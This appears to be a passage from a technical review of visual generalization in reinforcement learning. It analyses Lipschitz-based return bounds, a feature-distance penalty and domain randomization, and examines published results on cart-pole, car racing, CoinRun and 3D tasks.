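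The same constants also appear in theory about how far one training update can safely move a policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved a bound containing 1/(1 − γ)², but reported that following it literally would make the updates very small. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that this kind of theory allows a total variation distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ) per update, which is 0.0013 for γ = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

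The bound of Schulman and colleagues limits the error in a prediction of the new return. It contains the square of the largest change in the policy, so a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.0001, which makes the bound look much stronger than Proposition 1. But the predicted change in return can itself be proportional to the change in the policy, so the bound doesn't show that small changes in the policy are harmless.

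### The largest change or the average change?

K is a worst case over all states, including those the agent almost never visits. Suppose the policy acts the same on white and green except at one extreme angle of the pole, where it pushes left on white and right on green. The total variation distance there is 1, so K·d is at least 1 and both bounds are at least 200. Proposition 1 gives the same result even if the pole reaches that angle only once in 10,000 steps.

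Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that instead uses the average change in the policy over the states that one of the two policies visits, with later visits counting for less. In its simplest form, the bound limits the gap in return to 2 r_max/(1 − γ)² times this average. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the same formula for an expert and its copy. The looser bound of Proposition 1 multiplies the same constant by the maximum change, which is never smaller than the average, so this bound is always at least as strong. In the example, if the extreme angle accounts for 0.0001 of the visits on white, the gap is at most 2 instead of 200.

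The average is also easier to measure. The agent acts in the reference version during training, so a program can render the states it visits there in other colours and compare the action probabilities. Schulman and colleagues also used an average, because limiting the change in every state was impractical. They limited the average KL divergence and found that this performed about as well in their experiments.

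### Is the image distance needed?

The proof uses K and d only to bound the change in action probabilities between the two renderings by K·d. It still holds if K·d is replaced by D, the largest such change, and D is at most K·d.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved nearly the same bound as Proposition 1. They showed that if an adversary can replace each observation with any other from an allowed set, the loss of reward is at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·r_max times the largest change in the action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the constant is 19,802, against 20,000 in Proposition 1. Their bound doesn't include the image distance. They used it to justify penalising changes in the policy's output directly.

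K·d can be far larger than D. Suppose the background can be any shade of grey from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the distance between two images is the difference in shade. Suppose also that in one state the probability of pushing right is 0.50 at shade 0.50 and 0.52 at shade 0.51. The probability changes by 0.02 over a distance of 0.01, so K is at least 2. Black and white are 1 apart, so K·d is at least 2 for that pair and both bounds are useless. Yet the policy may give the same action probabilities for black and white, in which case D = 0 and the returns are equal.

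For a given pair of renderings, the distance d contributes nothing to the guarantee, as a change of units shows. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes d 255 times larger and K 255 times smaller, so their product stays the same. A value of K is therefore meaningless unless the image distance is specified. K does provide a single number that covers every pair of renderings in the range, and reassurance that a slight change of colour has only a slight effect.

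Proposition 1 can give no bound at all for some policies. After training, a deep Q-learning agent normally takes the highest-valued action with probability 1, so the total variation distance between its action probabilities on two renderings of a state is either 0 or 1. If the range includes every shade between two colours and the agent acts differently on those two, its action has to switch somewhere in between, across an arbitrarily small difference in shade, which makes K infinite. For such an agent and a continuous range of colours, K is therefore either zero, in which case Proposition 1 guarantees identical returns, or infinite, in which case it gives no bound. This is a gap between the theory and the cart-pole experiments, which used deep Q-learning. The average bound still works, because the average change is the share of visited states in which the action on green differs from the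 action on white. If that share is 0.001, the returns differ by at most 20.

Continuous actions cause a similar problem. If a car's policy steers by exactly 0.500 on white and exactly 0.501 on green, the total variation distance is 1, although the two actions are nearly the same. The proof no longer works if we measure the difference between the steering angles instead. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that errors can grow exponentially over time even when the expert and its copy are both Lipschitz in this ordinary sense. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) also proves exponential growth for imitation with continuous actions. If a system magnifies any deviation by 10% per step and the agent adds an error of 0.001 at each step, the deviation is about 138 after 100 steps. Proposition 1 is still true in such a case, but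 only because the total variation distance is already 1, so the bound allows any outcome.

### A small gap is not a high score

Proposition 1 limits the difference between two returns, but both can be low. For example, an agent that ignores the image and chooses left or right at random has K = 0, and it drops the pole equally soon on every background.

Definitions of visual generalization often have the same loophole. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as generalizing visually if its expected return stays the same when irrelevant aspects of the image change. The coin-tossing agent meets this definition. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that a policy that fails in both training and testing can show only a small gap between the two, so their benchmark also records how far the agent gets and whether it completes the task.

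Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the two goals conflict. Their adversary makes each state look like a different one, so the policy that is best without the adversary earns nothing. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. Nuisance variation is a much easier case because a green background doesn't make one pole angle look like another, so the task allows both K = 0 and a high return.

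Subtracting the bound from the return in the reference version gives the minimum guaranteed return in the other version. For cart-pole, the bound is 6 when K·d = 0.001, so an agent with a return of 85 on white will have at least 79 on green, while one with a return of 10 on white is guaranteed only 4.

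## Does the penalty control the policy's Lipschitz constant?

Training reduces the average squared distance between f(s) and f(φ(s)) without ever calculating K. The theoretical argument works only if reducing that distance also reduces K. In the first version of their paper, Slaoui and colleagues stated without proof that minimising the penalty minimises K over the states the agent visits. In a later version, they supported the link with an experiment on the three-by-three grid.

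If the penalty reaches exactly zero, every rendering of a visited state has the same features. The head then gives the same action probabilities for all of them, so the policy's Lipschitz constant K over those states is 0. But training normally stops at a small positive penalty, and K can be very large even when the penalty is small.

### From features to action probabilities

Suppose the head is a single layer followed by a softmax, as in a typical policy-gradient agent. The layer computes a score for each action, z = W f(s) + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a vector of offsets. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the results by their sum. How far can the probabilities move when the features move by a given distance?

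If the scores change by a tiny amount v, the probability of action a changes by π(a)(v_a − v̄), where v̄ is the mean of v weighted by the action probabilities. The total variation distance between the old and new probabilities is half the sum of the absolute changes, which is half the average absolute deviation of v from its mean. The average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation, which is at most half the range of v (its largest entry minus its smallest). The total variation distance is therefore at most a quarter of the range. The range is at most √2 times the length of v, since (x − y)² ≤ 2(x² + y²), so the total variation distance is at most √2/4 = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, times the length of v.

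We can break a large change in the scores into many tiny ones along a straight line. The factor applies to each of them, so it applies to the whole change. The change in the scores is W multiplied by the change in the features. Its length is at most ‖W‖ times the feature distance, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector, also known as its largest singular value. The result is:

D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|φ(s))) ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖ / (2√2)

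*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that a softmax at least halves the distance between two sets of scores in any of the usual ℓp norms. Earlier work often assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for Euclidean distance. With two actions, the constant of 1/2 gives exactly the factor 1/(2√2) above.

In the earlier example, the features are (1.0, 0.5) on white and (0.6, 0.8) on green, a distance of 0.5. Both heads have ‖W‖ = 5, so the limit is 0.88 for each. The probability of "right" changes by 0.42 with the weights 4 and −3, and not at all with 3 and 4. The formula gives a valid but loose limit because it is based on the features moving in the direction to which the head is most sensitive.

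We can easily remove part of this slack by subtracting the same quantity from both scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. Replacing the weights (4, −3) for "right" and (0, 0) for "left" with (2, −1.5) and (−2, 1.5) lowers ‖W‖ to 3.54 and the limit to 0.63.

Proposition 1 gave a useful limit on the loss of return only when the policy changed by less than 1 − γ (0.01 for γ = 0.99) in every state. With ‖W‖ = 5, the formula guarantees a change this small if the features differ by less than 0.0057, which is a squared distance of 0.00003. The squared distance in the example is 0.25, almost 8,000 times larger. The limit doubles for two backgrounds that both differ from the reference, such as green and red, because the penalty compares each only with the white reference.

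If the penalty compares features from an earlier hidden layer, the head has several layers, and ‖W‖ must account for all of them. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses the standard rule that the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. Two layers with a constant of 5 each could magnify a feature difference up to 25 times, which is a reason to place the penalty late in the network.

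### Small features and large weights

A network can halve all its features and double W without changing its policy. In the example, the features become (0.5, 0.25) and (0.3, 0.4), and the head multiplies them by 8 and −6. The score for "right" is still 2.5 on white and 0 on green, but the squared distance drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. Dividing the original features by ten and multiplying W by ten would reduce the distance to 0.0025, and the agent would still react to the background exactly as before.

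The penalty favours smaller weights in the feature extractor, and gradient descent on L_RL can restore the scores by enlarging W, which receives no gradient from the penalty. The size of this effect depends on the network and the learning rate. A falling penalty during training doesn't show whether the network has learned to ignore the background or has merely shrunk its features. Reporting ‖W‖ alongside the penalty would help distinguish the two.

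One remedy is to fix the scale of the head. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each weight matrix in a walking robot's policy by its largest singular value. Doing this to the head alone would keep ‖W‖ at 1, so the policy could change by at most 0.35 times the feature distance. Another option is to divide each feature vector by its length, which stops the features from shrinking, but W can still grow.

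Using both together would be too strict. If the features have length 1, ‖W‖ is 1 and the head has no offsets, the scores of two actions can differ by at most √2, so the probability of either action never exceeds 0.80. A cart-pole agent would therefore push the wrong way at least one time in five. Multiplying the scores by a fixed number, such as 5, would fix this while keeping a known limit. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) similarly argues that no single Lipschitz constant suits every region of a policy's input space, so imposing one can rule out the best policy.

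### An average instead of a maximum

K is a maximum over states, whereas the penalty is an average. Suppose one pair of renderings in 10,000 has a squared feature distance of 1 and the rest match exactly. The penalty is then 0.0001, but with ‖W‖ = 5, the probability of "right" in that pair could still go from 0.97 on white to 0.03 on green.

By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs whose squared feature distance is c or more can't exceed the average squared distance divided by c. If the average is 0.0001, at most 1% of pairs have a squared distance of 0.01 or more, which means a feature distance of 0.1 or more. The inequality doesn't restrict which pairs these are, so they might all come from the moments when the pole is about to fall and the choice of push matters most.

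The average bound of Achiam and colleagues suits the penalty better than Proposition 1 because it requires only the average change in the policy over the states visited in the reference version. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so a penalty of 0.0001 means an average feature distance of at most 0.01. With ‖W‖ = 5, the policy changes by at most 0.018 on average. The gap in return, averaged over the colours in the range, is then at most 20,000 × 0.018, or about 350. This bound is no help, because no gap can exceed 200. Guaranteeing an average gap of 20 or less would require a penalty of about 0.0000003.

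The penalty and the average bound also weight states differently. The bound gives less weight to states late in an episode, while deep Q-learning draws its batches from the replay memory, which holds steps from earlier, worse versions of the policy and from random exploratory actions. The older steps may still be useful, because they include dangerous pole angles that a well-trained agent seldom reaches.

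Training could penalise the largest feature distance in each batch instead of the mean. This would catch some rare mismatches that barely affect the mean, but only among the sampled images, and it would make the gradient noisier.

### Dividing by the image distance

A small penalty does not guarantee a small K, because K measures the change in the policy relative to the change in the image, and the penalty ignores how far apart the two images are. Suppose the background can be any shade of grey x between 0 and 1, and one feature shifts by 0.01·sin(1000x). Its values on two backgrounds never differ by more than 0.02, so it never adds more than 0.0004 to the penalty, but it rises or falls at a rate of up to 10 per unit of shade. Replacing 1000 with 1,000,000 raises that rate to 10,000 and leaves the 0.0004 limit unchanged. If the head gives this feature any weight, K can therefore be made as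 large as we like.

By contrast, a feature that rises steadily from 0 on black to 1 on white changes at a rate of only 1 but contributes up to 1 to the penalty. The penalty therefore falls mainly on large differences and can leave steep but tiny ripples in place.

This is the right priority for the agent's reward. The proof of Proposition 1 requires only D, the largest change in the policy between two renderings, and a ripple too small to noticeably alter the action probabilities does no harm. Slaoui and colleagues would have had a stronger case by claiming that the penalty reduces D.

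To reduce K, one could divide each squared feature distance by the squared image distance, or penalise the slope directly, as tangent propagation did for handwritten digits. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) describes a version for robot control. If a policy's output varies smoothly, training can limit the size of its Jacobian (the table of slopes of every action with respect to every input) at each observation.

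### Agents that take the highest-valued action

The cart-pole agents of Slaoui and colleagues take the action with the highest value, so the softmax formula doesn't apply to them. These agents change their action only if the features move far enough to reverse the order of the action values.

When the features move by a distance δ, the difference between two action values changes by at most √2·‖W‖·δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and ‖W‖ is 50, larger than before because action values are larger than typical scores. The difference can then change by at most 0.71. If "right" is worth 60 and "left" 58 on white, the agent still pushes right on green. If "left" is instead worth 59.5, the agent may switch.

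A small feature distance therefore can't guarantee the same action everywhere, but it limits how much return the agent can lose by switching. The agent switches only if the two actions' values on white are within √2·‖W‖·δ of each other. If those values are accurate, the loss of return is at most √2·‖W‖·δ/(1 − γ), by an identity that Achiam and colleagues trace to Kakade and Langford. With ‖W‖ = 50 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 71 for δ = 0.01 and 7 for δ = 0.001, compared with a return of 87 for a perfect episode.

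This is a better justification for using the penalty with deep Q-learning than the Lipschitz argument, because K is either zero or infinite for such an agent when the range of colours is continuous. But it requires accurate action values on white and small feature distances in the states the agent visits on green. The penalty is computed from episodes on white, so the features may differ more if the agent drifts into unfamiliar states on green.

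The agent could also sample its actions from a softmax of the action values divided by a temperature T. The policy then changes by at most ‖W‖·δ/(2√2·T), which is 0.18 for T = 1 in the example. But with T = 1, the agent would take the worse of two actions 27% of the time when their values differ by 1. Lowering T makes such mistakes rarer but raises the limit in proportion to 1/T.

### The gridworld test

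The three-by-three grid is small enough to calculate K exactly. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move only up or right. It loses 1 point for trying to leave the grid. Slaoui and colleagues trained 20 agents with different random seeds for each value of λ, with +5 as the reference value of the irrelevant input.

For each agent, they measured the difference in return between the +5 version and the −5 version. They then calculated K from the action probabilities in every state and substituted it into the tighter bound of Proposition 1. Both the measured difference and the bound shrank as λ increased.

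This is direct evidence that the penalty can lower K. The calculation covered all states, including any that the trained agent rarely visits, so averaging did not hide a large K elsewhere. The result also means that growth in the head's weights did not cancel the effect of closer features. Every measured difference lies below the bound, but this adds no further support because Proposition 1 guarantees it.

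However, the grid is too simple to test the other weaknesses. Each state has only two renderings, always the same distance apart, so no nearly identical pair can produce a large ratio. The agent also samples its actions from a softmax, so the policy never switches abruptly. And with nine squares, few states are rare enough to have little effect on an average.

Slaoui and colleagues also checked whether agents took the same path to the goal for both values of the input. Agents trained with the penalty always did, compared with 86% of agents trained by domain randomization. The first version of the paper bases this comparison on 100 training runs. If the randomized agents had chosen separately between the two equally good paths for each input, their paths would have matched only about half the time, so most of them already used one solution for both inputs. Since both paths earn the same reward,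 the comparison shows that the penalty makes behaviour more consistent, but not that it improves performance.

### A bound based on feature distance

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tried to connect feature distance to reward without using K. They considered agents with continuous actions, such as the forces that move a simulated body's joints, and specified in a shorter version of the work, *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that the policy is deterministic. They measured the change in the policy by the distance between two actions, which avoids the problem total variation distance has with continuous actions.

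The theory assumes that the next state and the reward are Lipschitz functions of the current state and the action, that the action is a Lipschitz function of the features, and that the features are a Lipschitz function of the image. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that f(s) and f(φ(s)) differ by at most some number ϱ in every state. The starting state and the dynamics may differ slightly between training and testing. To compare two episodes fairly, the theory fixes the outcomes of all random events before the episodes begin.

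When only the appearance changes, their bound on the gap in return is:

L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

N is the number of steps in the episode, L_r is the largest rate at which the reward changes with the action, and L_π is the largest rate at which the action changes with the features. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the last factor is almost exactly 100. The looser bound of Proposition 1 contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000, so this result looks far stronger.

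The improvement comes from a step in the proof that ignores how mistakes build up. The proof follows a single sequence of states and, at each state, compares the reward for the action the agent would choose on white with the reward for the action it would choose on green. In a real episode on green, a different push would lead to a different next state, and the two episodes would diverge.

Suppose the reward in pole balancing falls smoothly as the pole tilts and doesn't depend on the push. L_r is then 0, so the bound is 0 however different the features are. But an agent that pushes the wrong way on green will still drop the pole and lose most of its reward. The bound holds for rewards compared along a fixed sequence of states, but not for the return an agent would get in the new environment.

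The bound can be repaired with Lyu and colleagues' separate term for test environments with slightly different dynamics, which allows the states to drift apart. This term applies because a wrong action has the same effect on the next state as an error in the dynamics. If L_a is the largest rate at which the next state changes with the action, then each step adds at most L_a·L_π·ϱ to the distance between the two states. The existing distance also grows by at most a factor of ν per step, where ν depends on the dynamics and on how the agent reacts to the changed state.

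If ν = 1, the distance grows steadily, and the bound again contains the square of 1/(1 − γ). If ν = 1.1, the distance can grow exponentially, and with γ = 0.99 the bound grows without limit as episodes get longer. In both cases the repaired bound is still proportional to ϱ, so bringing the features closer still reduces the most the agent can lose. But unless small errors shrink on their own in the task, that maximum can be much larger than the original formula gives.

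Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics can change abruptly, as when a robot falls over. They show that a jump of limited size adds a constant to the bound, and accept that the theory fails if jumps can be arbitrarily large. A fuller version of the bound adds a term for training on only n episodes, proportional to √(m/n), where m is the number of parameters in the policy. For a policy with a million parameters trained for 500 episodes, √(m/n) is about 45 before multiplying by the other constants, so this term would make the bound useless for most deep networks.

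The bound contains the product L_π·ϱ, just as the softmax formula contains the product of ‖W‖ and the feature distance. Halving the features halves ϱ and doubles L_π, leaving the bound unchanged. The bound therefore doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that feature distance is the only factor a designer can control. They recognise elsewhere in the paper that methods for making policies more robust can reduce L_π.

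### Feature and policy changes in six algorithms

Lyu and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their theory. The experiments used the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents learn to control simulated bodies against a clean background and then face new colours or a video in the background.

They first checked the assumption that actions change gradually with features. They recorded ten episodes of a trained agent making a two-legged figure walk and sampled 10,000 random pairs of states. For each pair, they plotted the squared difference between the actions against the squared difference between the features, then repeated this with videos in the background. They treated the assumption as confirmed because a straight line through the origin could be drawn above all the points. This is a very weak test, because such a line exists for any finite set of points unless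 a pair has identical features but different actions.

The plots also can't be used to estimate K, because each pair consists of two different states against the same kind of background. They show how steeply the rest of the policy responds to its features. With videos in the background, the largest ratio of squared action difference to squared feature difference was 24 for DrQ, an agent trained with simple image alterations, and 7.8 for PIE-G, which uses an image network pretrained on photographs. The square roots of these ratios show that the action changed by up to 4.9 units per unit of feature distance for DrQ and 2.8 for PIE-G. These figures are hard to compare on their own because the two networks may use features of very different sizes.

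A second set of measurements used the same comparison as the penalty. Lyu and colleagues trained six algorithms for 500,000 steps each and recorded 1,000-step episodes in the clean environment. They then changed only the colours or the background and measured the average squared change in the features and in the actions for the same states, using 100 episodes and five random seeds. The easier video test has ten videos. The harder one has up to 100 that switch quickly, and also removes the ground from the image.

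In a task where a cart has to swing a pole up, features and actions changed more with DrQ, CURL and PAD than with SODA, SVEA and PIE-G. Lyu and colleagues report the same pattern for the walking figure and a finger that spins an object. Of the three algorithms with smaller changes, PIE-G and SVEA are among the best of all six in unfamiliar surroundings, and SODA trains its encoder to give similar features for different views of the same state.

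There were exceptions when the figure only had to stand. DrQ's features changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more with new colours and with the harder videos. With the easier videos, both its features and its actions changed less than SVEA's, and its average return was higher, 873 against 795. Where the two measures disagreed, Lyu and colleagues judged the change in actions to be the better guide to how well an algorithm would generalize, because it depends on both the feature distance and the steepness of the policy.

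This is an example of the scaling problem, in which a small feature distance in one network can matter more than a large one in another. Feature distance is therefore more reliable for comparing checkpoints or settings of the same network than for comparing different algorithms. The association between smaller changes and better performance doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the six algorithms also differ in their training images, their losses and, for PIE-G, their pretrained encoder. Varying only λ and measuring ‖W‖, the feature distance and the change in the policy would test the causal claim much more directly.

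### Other measurements of Lipschitz constants

A policy's sensitivity can depend greatly on the task. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports Lipschitz constants for robot-control policies with three network designs and two training methods. The averages ranged from 0.22 to 1.33 for pushing a T-shaped block, from 1.34 to 1.86 for hanging a tool, and from 11.4 to 15.4 for a set of kitchen tasks. Some averages were very uncertain, including the highest one for the block, 1.33 ± 1.14.

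These policies received the state directly rather than an image, so the constants describe reactions to information that the robot needs. A kitchen robot, for example, may have to respond sharply to a small change in a handle's position. Its high constant doesn't imply that new wallpaper would affect its behaviour, so K has to be measured separately by comparing renderings of the same state.

Calculating an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant doesn't solve this problem, because the bound covers every possible change in the input, relevant or not. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) calculates such a bound for a policy that controls heating and cooling. It uses LipSDP, an optimisation method that accounts for how the layers work together and gives a tighter bound than multiplying their separate constants.

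*Don't Touch What Matters* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses local sensitivity to decide which parts of an image to alter during training. Its method treats pixels with large Lipschitz constants as relevant to the task and alters only the others. It outperformed earlier methods on three visual control benchmarks. However, a network can also be sensitive to irrelevant pixels. In the toy network with w = 5, the output depends strongly on the background brightness, so a method of this kind could classify the background as relevant and fail to remove that dependence.

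A more suitable measurement would be fairly easy for the cart-pole, because its plain background colour consists of only three numbers. A program could take the states an agent visits, vary the background's red, green and blue values slightly, and record how fast the action probabilities change. This would estimate the local Lipschitz constant over background colours alone. Comparing the probabilities for colours far apart in the range would estimate D, which matters more for the reward.

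## What happened when agents were tested on new colours and textures?

In 2019, Slaoui and colleagues tested the feature penalty on the visual cart-pole and a car-racing game, changing only the background colour in both. They added more comparisons in a revised paper in 2020. Lee and colleagues tested their related method on more varied scenery in 2019.

### Cart-pole on coloured backgrounds

For the cart-pole, Slaoui and colleagues trained three kinds of agent with deep Q-learning, using ten random seeds for each. The normal agent saw only a white background. The randomized agent got a new background colour in each episode. The regularized agent acted only against a white background, while the feature penalty compared the white images with coloured ones. All three had the same settings and number of training steps.

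The experiments used two randomization ranges. The smaller kept red, green and blue each at 0.5 or above, which gives an eighth of all colours, all fairly pale. The larger covered half of all colours.

The normal and regularized agents learned equally fast, and the larger range did not slow the regularized agent down. The randomized agent learned more slowly on the small range and reached lower scores on the large one. These are training scores, so the regularized agent was scored on white and the randomized agent on many colours. They show that the penalty did not hinder learning, but a fair comparison requires testing the agents on the same colours.

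Slaoui and colleagues fixed the green component at its maximum, varied red and blue, and measured each agent's average score over 1,000 steps at every colour. The regularized agent scored well everywhere. The randomized agent did well on some colours and badly on others, although it had trained on the whole range. A perfect episode lasts 200 steps, so a good agent's score at each colour averages only about five episodes. These scores also come from a single training seed per agent, so they serve more as an illustration than as a reliable measurement.

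A test on shades of grey is stronger evidence because it used all ten seeds. The regularized agents consistently outscored the randomized ones on shades between white and mid-grey, which lie inside the larger range. Neither kind did well on darker greys outside that range. Domain randomization therefore produced uneven policies for colours in this game, a problem Mehta and colleagues had documented only for changes in dynamics.

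Comparing the agents after equal numbers of training steps may have favoured the regularized agent, because its penalty needs extra computation at every update. With the same computing time, the randomized agent could have trained for more steps and might have caught up.

### What the cart-pole networks learned

Slaoui and colleagues suspected that the randomized agent had learned a different solution for each colour. To check, they recorded the states that a trained agent visited on a white background, rendered them in other colours from the larger range, and measured how much the network's estimate of the return varied. The standard deviation across colours, which would be 0 for a network that ignored the background, was 10.1 for the normal agent, 6.2 for the randomized agent and 3.7 for the regularized agent, averaged over the ten seeds.

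The penalty therefore reduced the variation by 63% compared with normal training and by 40% compared with domain randomization. A spread of 3.7 is small but not negligible relative to a perfect return of about 87. It is hard to say how much of it affects behaviour, because the agent acts as it did on white if a green background adds 3.7 to the values of both "left" and "right", but may push the wrong way if only one of them rises.

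The researchers also plotted the features using t-SNE, a method that places points with many coordinates in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. For the same states on pink and green backgrounds, the regularized agent's features overlapped, while the randomized agent's formed two separate groups. The same happened when they trained agents on only very dark and very light colours.

The overlap is expected because the penalty directly reduces the distance between features, and it confirms that training worked. The separate groups are more interesting because nothing forced the randomized agent to keep the colours apart. They are consistent with the agent having learned a separate solution for each colour, but they don't prove it, because the head could still turn both groups of features into the same actions.

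### Car racing with every background colour

In the second game, the agent drives a car around a track. It receives two stacked colour images of 96 by 96 pixels and chooses 200 actions per episode, each lasting five frames. Skipping frames made training much faster, but it meant the agent could not score above 900, which is possible in the original game. During randomization, part of the background could take any colour.

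Slaoui and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, using five seeds per method. They also tested two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and weight decay, on the original background only. During training, dropout randomly switches off units of the network, with probability 0.1 in this study, and weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. Another method, EPOpt-PPO, is a variant of domain randomization that trains only on the versions where the agent scores below its average.

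The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Agent | Original background | All colours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 554 ± 68 | 60 ± 53 |
| Randomized | −17 ± 33 | −35 ± 9 |
| Dropout | 696 ± 107 | 154 ± 86 |
| Weight decay | 692 ± 55 | 61 ± 15 |
| EPOpt-PPO | −14 ± 28 | −7 ± 47 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 10 | 622 ± 81 | 324 ± 51 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 50 | 640 ± 40 | 553 ± 80 |

When the colour changed, the normal agent kept 11% of its score, while the agent with λ = 50 kept 86%. Five seeds are enough to establish a difference this large.

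The two settings of λ provide the best evidence that the penalty itself caused the improvement. The agents differed only in λ and scored about the same on the original background, but raising λ from 10 to 50 increased the score on all colours from 324 to 553. Lyu and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms could not isolate a cause like this. Slaoui and colleagues did not report a higher λ for this game, so it is unclear whether 50 is close to the best value or how high λ could go before the penalty hurt the driving.

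Dropout and weight decay both raised the score on the original background to about 690, slightly more than the penalty did. They helped much less on other colours, where weight decay made no difference and dropout's gain of 94 points has a margin of error of about 100. The toy network with w + b = 2 illustrates why weight decay is a poor substitute for the penalty. Weight decay would lead to the smallest weights that add up to 2, which are w = 1 and b = 1, so the feature would still react to the background's brightness.

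### A baseline that never learned to drive

The randomized agent scored −17 even on the original background. The standard version of the game subtracts 0.1 points per frame and divides 1,000 points among the tiles of the track, so a car that never moves scores about −100 after 1,000 frames. If Slaoui and colleagues kept this scoring, their randomized agents covered less than a tenth of the track.

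With this algorithm and this amount of training, practising on every colour prevented the agent from learning to drive, while the penalty did not. The penalty therefore has an advantage for anyone who needs a wide range of colours. But the randomized agent couldn't drive on any background, so it had no skill to carry over to new ones. The table therefore doesn't show whether the penalty generalizes better than domain randomization that works. Longer training, a larger network or a range that widens gradually might have produced a randomized agent that drove well enough for a useful comparison.

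EPOpt-PPO failed in the same way, so its result adds little. It is still somewhat informative because Mehta and colleagues had blamed uniform sampling for the problems of domain randomization, and EPOpt-PPO does not weight every version equally. However, focusing on low-scoring versions only helps once the scores reflect how hard each version is, and when the agent crashes on nearly every colour, a low score is mostly bad luck.

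*Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization* (Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues, 2021) also reports that visual randomization can drastically slow training and, on difficult tasks, stop the agent from learning at all. The researchers first trained the image-processing part of the network to ignore the randomization, then began reinforcement learning. Like the feature penalty, this means the agent doesn't have to learn from reward alone that the colours don't matter.

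### Unfamiliar scenery instead of flat colours

Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents for 100 million steps on a single level of CoinRun with a picture of a blue desert as the background. They then tested the agents on the same level with 26 other background pictures, including a seabed and the Milky Way. They trained each method three times.

Every method reached the coin in at least 93% of attempts on the desert background. On the new backgrounds, ordinary PPO succeeded 34.6% of the time. Dropout (25.3%), weight decay (34.1%) and batch normalization (31.5%), which rescales the signals inside the network, did not help. Simple alterations of the training images helped slightly at best. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation gave 43.1%, covering parts of the image with coloured boxes gave 41.9%, and removing colour gave 26.9%. The full method, with random convolutions and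 the feature penalty, reached 78.1%.

In a larger test, the agents trained on 500 levels using half of the game's artwork. Lee and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 different levels where the background, ground, character and obstacles all looked new. The full method succeeded on 58.7% of these, compared with 39.8% for the coloured boxes. Training on 500 levels did not teach agents to ignore appearance, because all those levels used the same limited set of pictures.

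The other two tasks were three-dimensional. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person game environment, the agent had 90 seconds to find objects in a maze, worth ten points each, and the test changed the walls and floors. In the other task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from a table, and the test changed the look of the table, floor and block. Lee and colleagues compared their method, trained on one version of each task, with PPO trained on one version and with domain randomization over several:

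| Task | PPO, one version | Domain randomization | Lee and colleagues' method, one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 versions) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 versions) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. This comparison is more useful than the one in car racing because the randomized agents did learn. Domain randomization roughly quadrupled the score in the maze and nearly tripled it in block lifting. But this was a weak form of domain randomization. The 16 mazes combined only four floors with four walls, and the 25 block-lifting scenes combined five table colours with five block colours, whereas random convolutions can produce a practically unlimited number of different images. The results also call for caution because they varied widely between runs, especially for domain randomization in block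 lifting, where the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean.

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. In the training pictures, all the dogs were light and all the cats were dark, and the test pictures reversed this. An ordinary network got 40.3% right, which is worse than guessing, so it had learned to rely on brightness. With their method, it got 84.4% right. Random convolutions can therefore keep a network from relying on a misleading visual clue, at least when other information, such as an animal's shape, is enough to give the correct answer.

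*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) compared several methods on simulated control tasks and found that training on altered images clearly worked best, and that altering colours helped further. The agents could cope with slight changes in camera position and lighting, but new textures and scenery still distracted them. A good result on plain coloured backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that a robot will work in a different room.

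### How much did the penalty contribute?

For the maze and the block, Lee and colleagues report only the combined effect of random convolutions and the penalty. For the single CoinRun level, they also trained agents without the penalty.

Nearly all of the gain on unseen backgrounds came from the random convolutions. The success rate was 76.7 ± 1.3% without the penalty and 78.1 ± 3.5% with it. With only three runs each, the true effect of the penalty could range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9.

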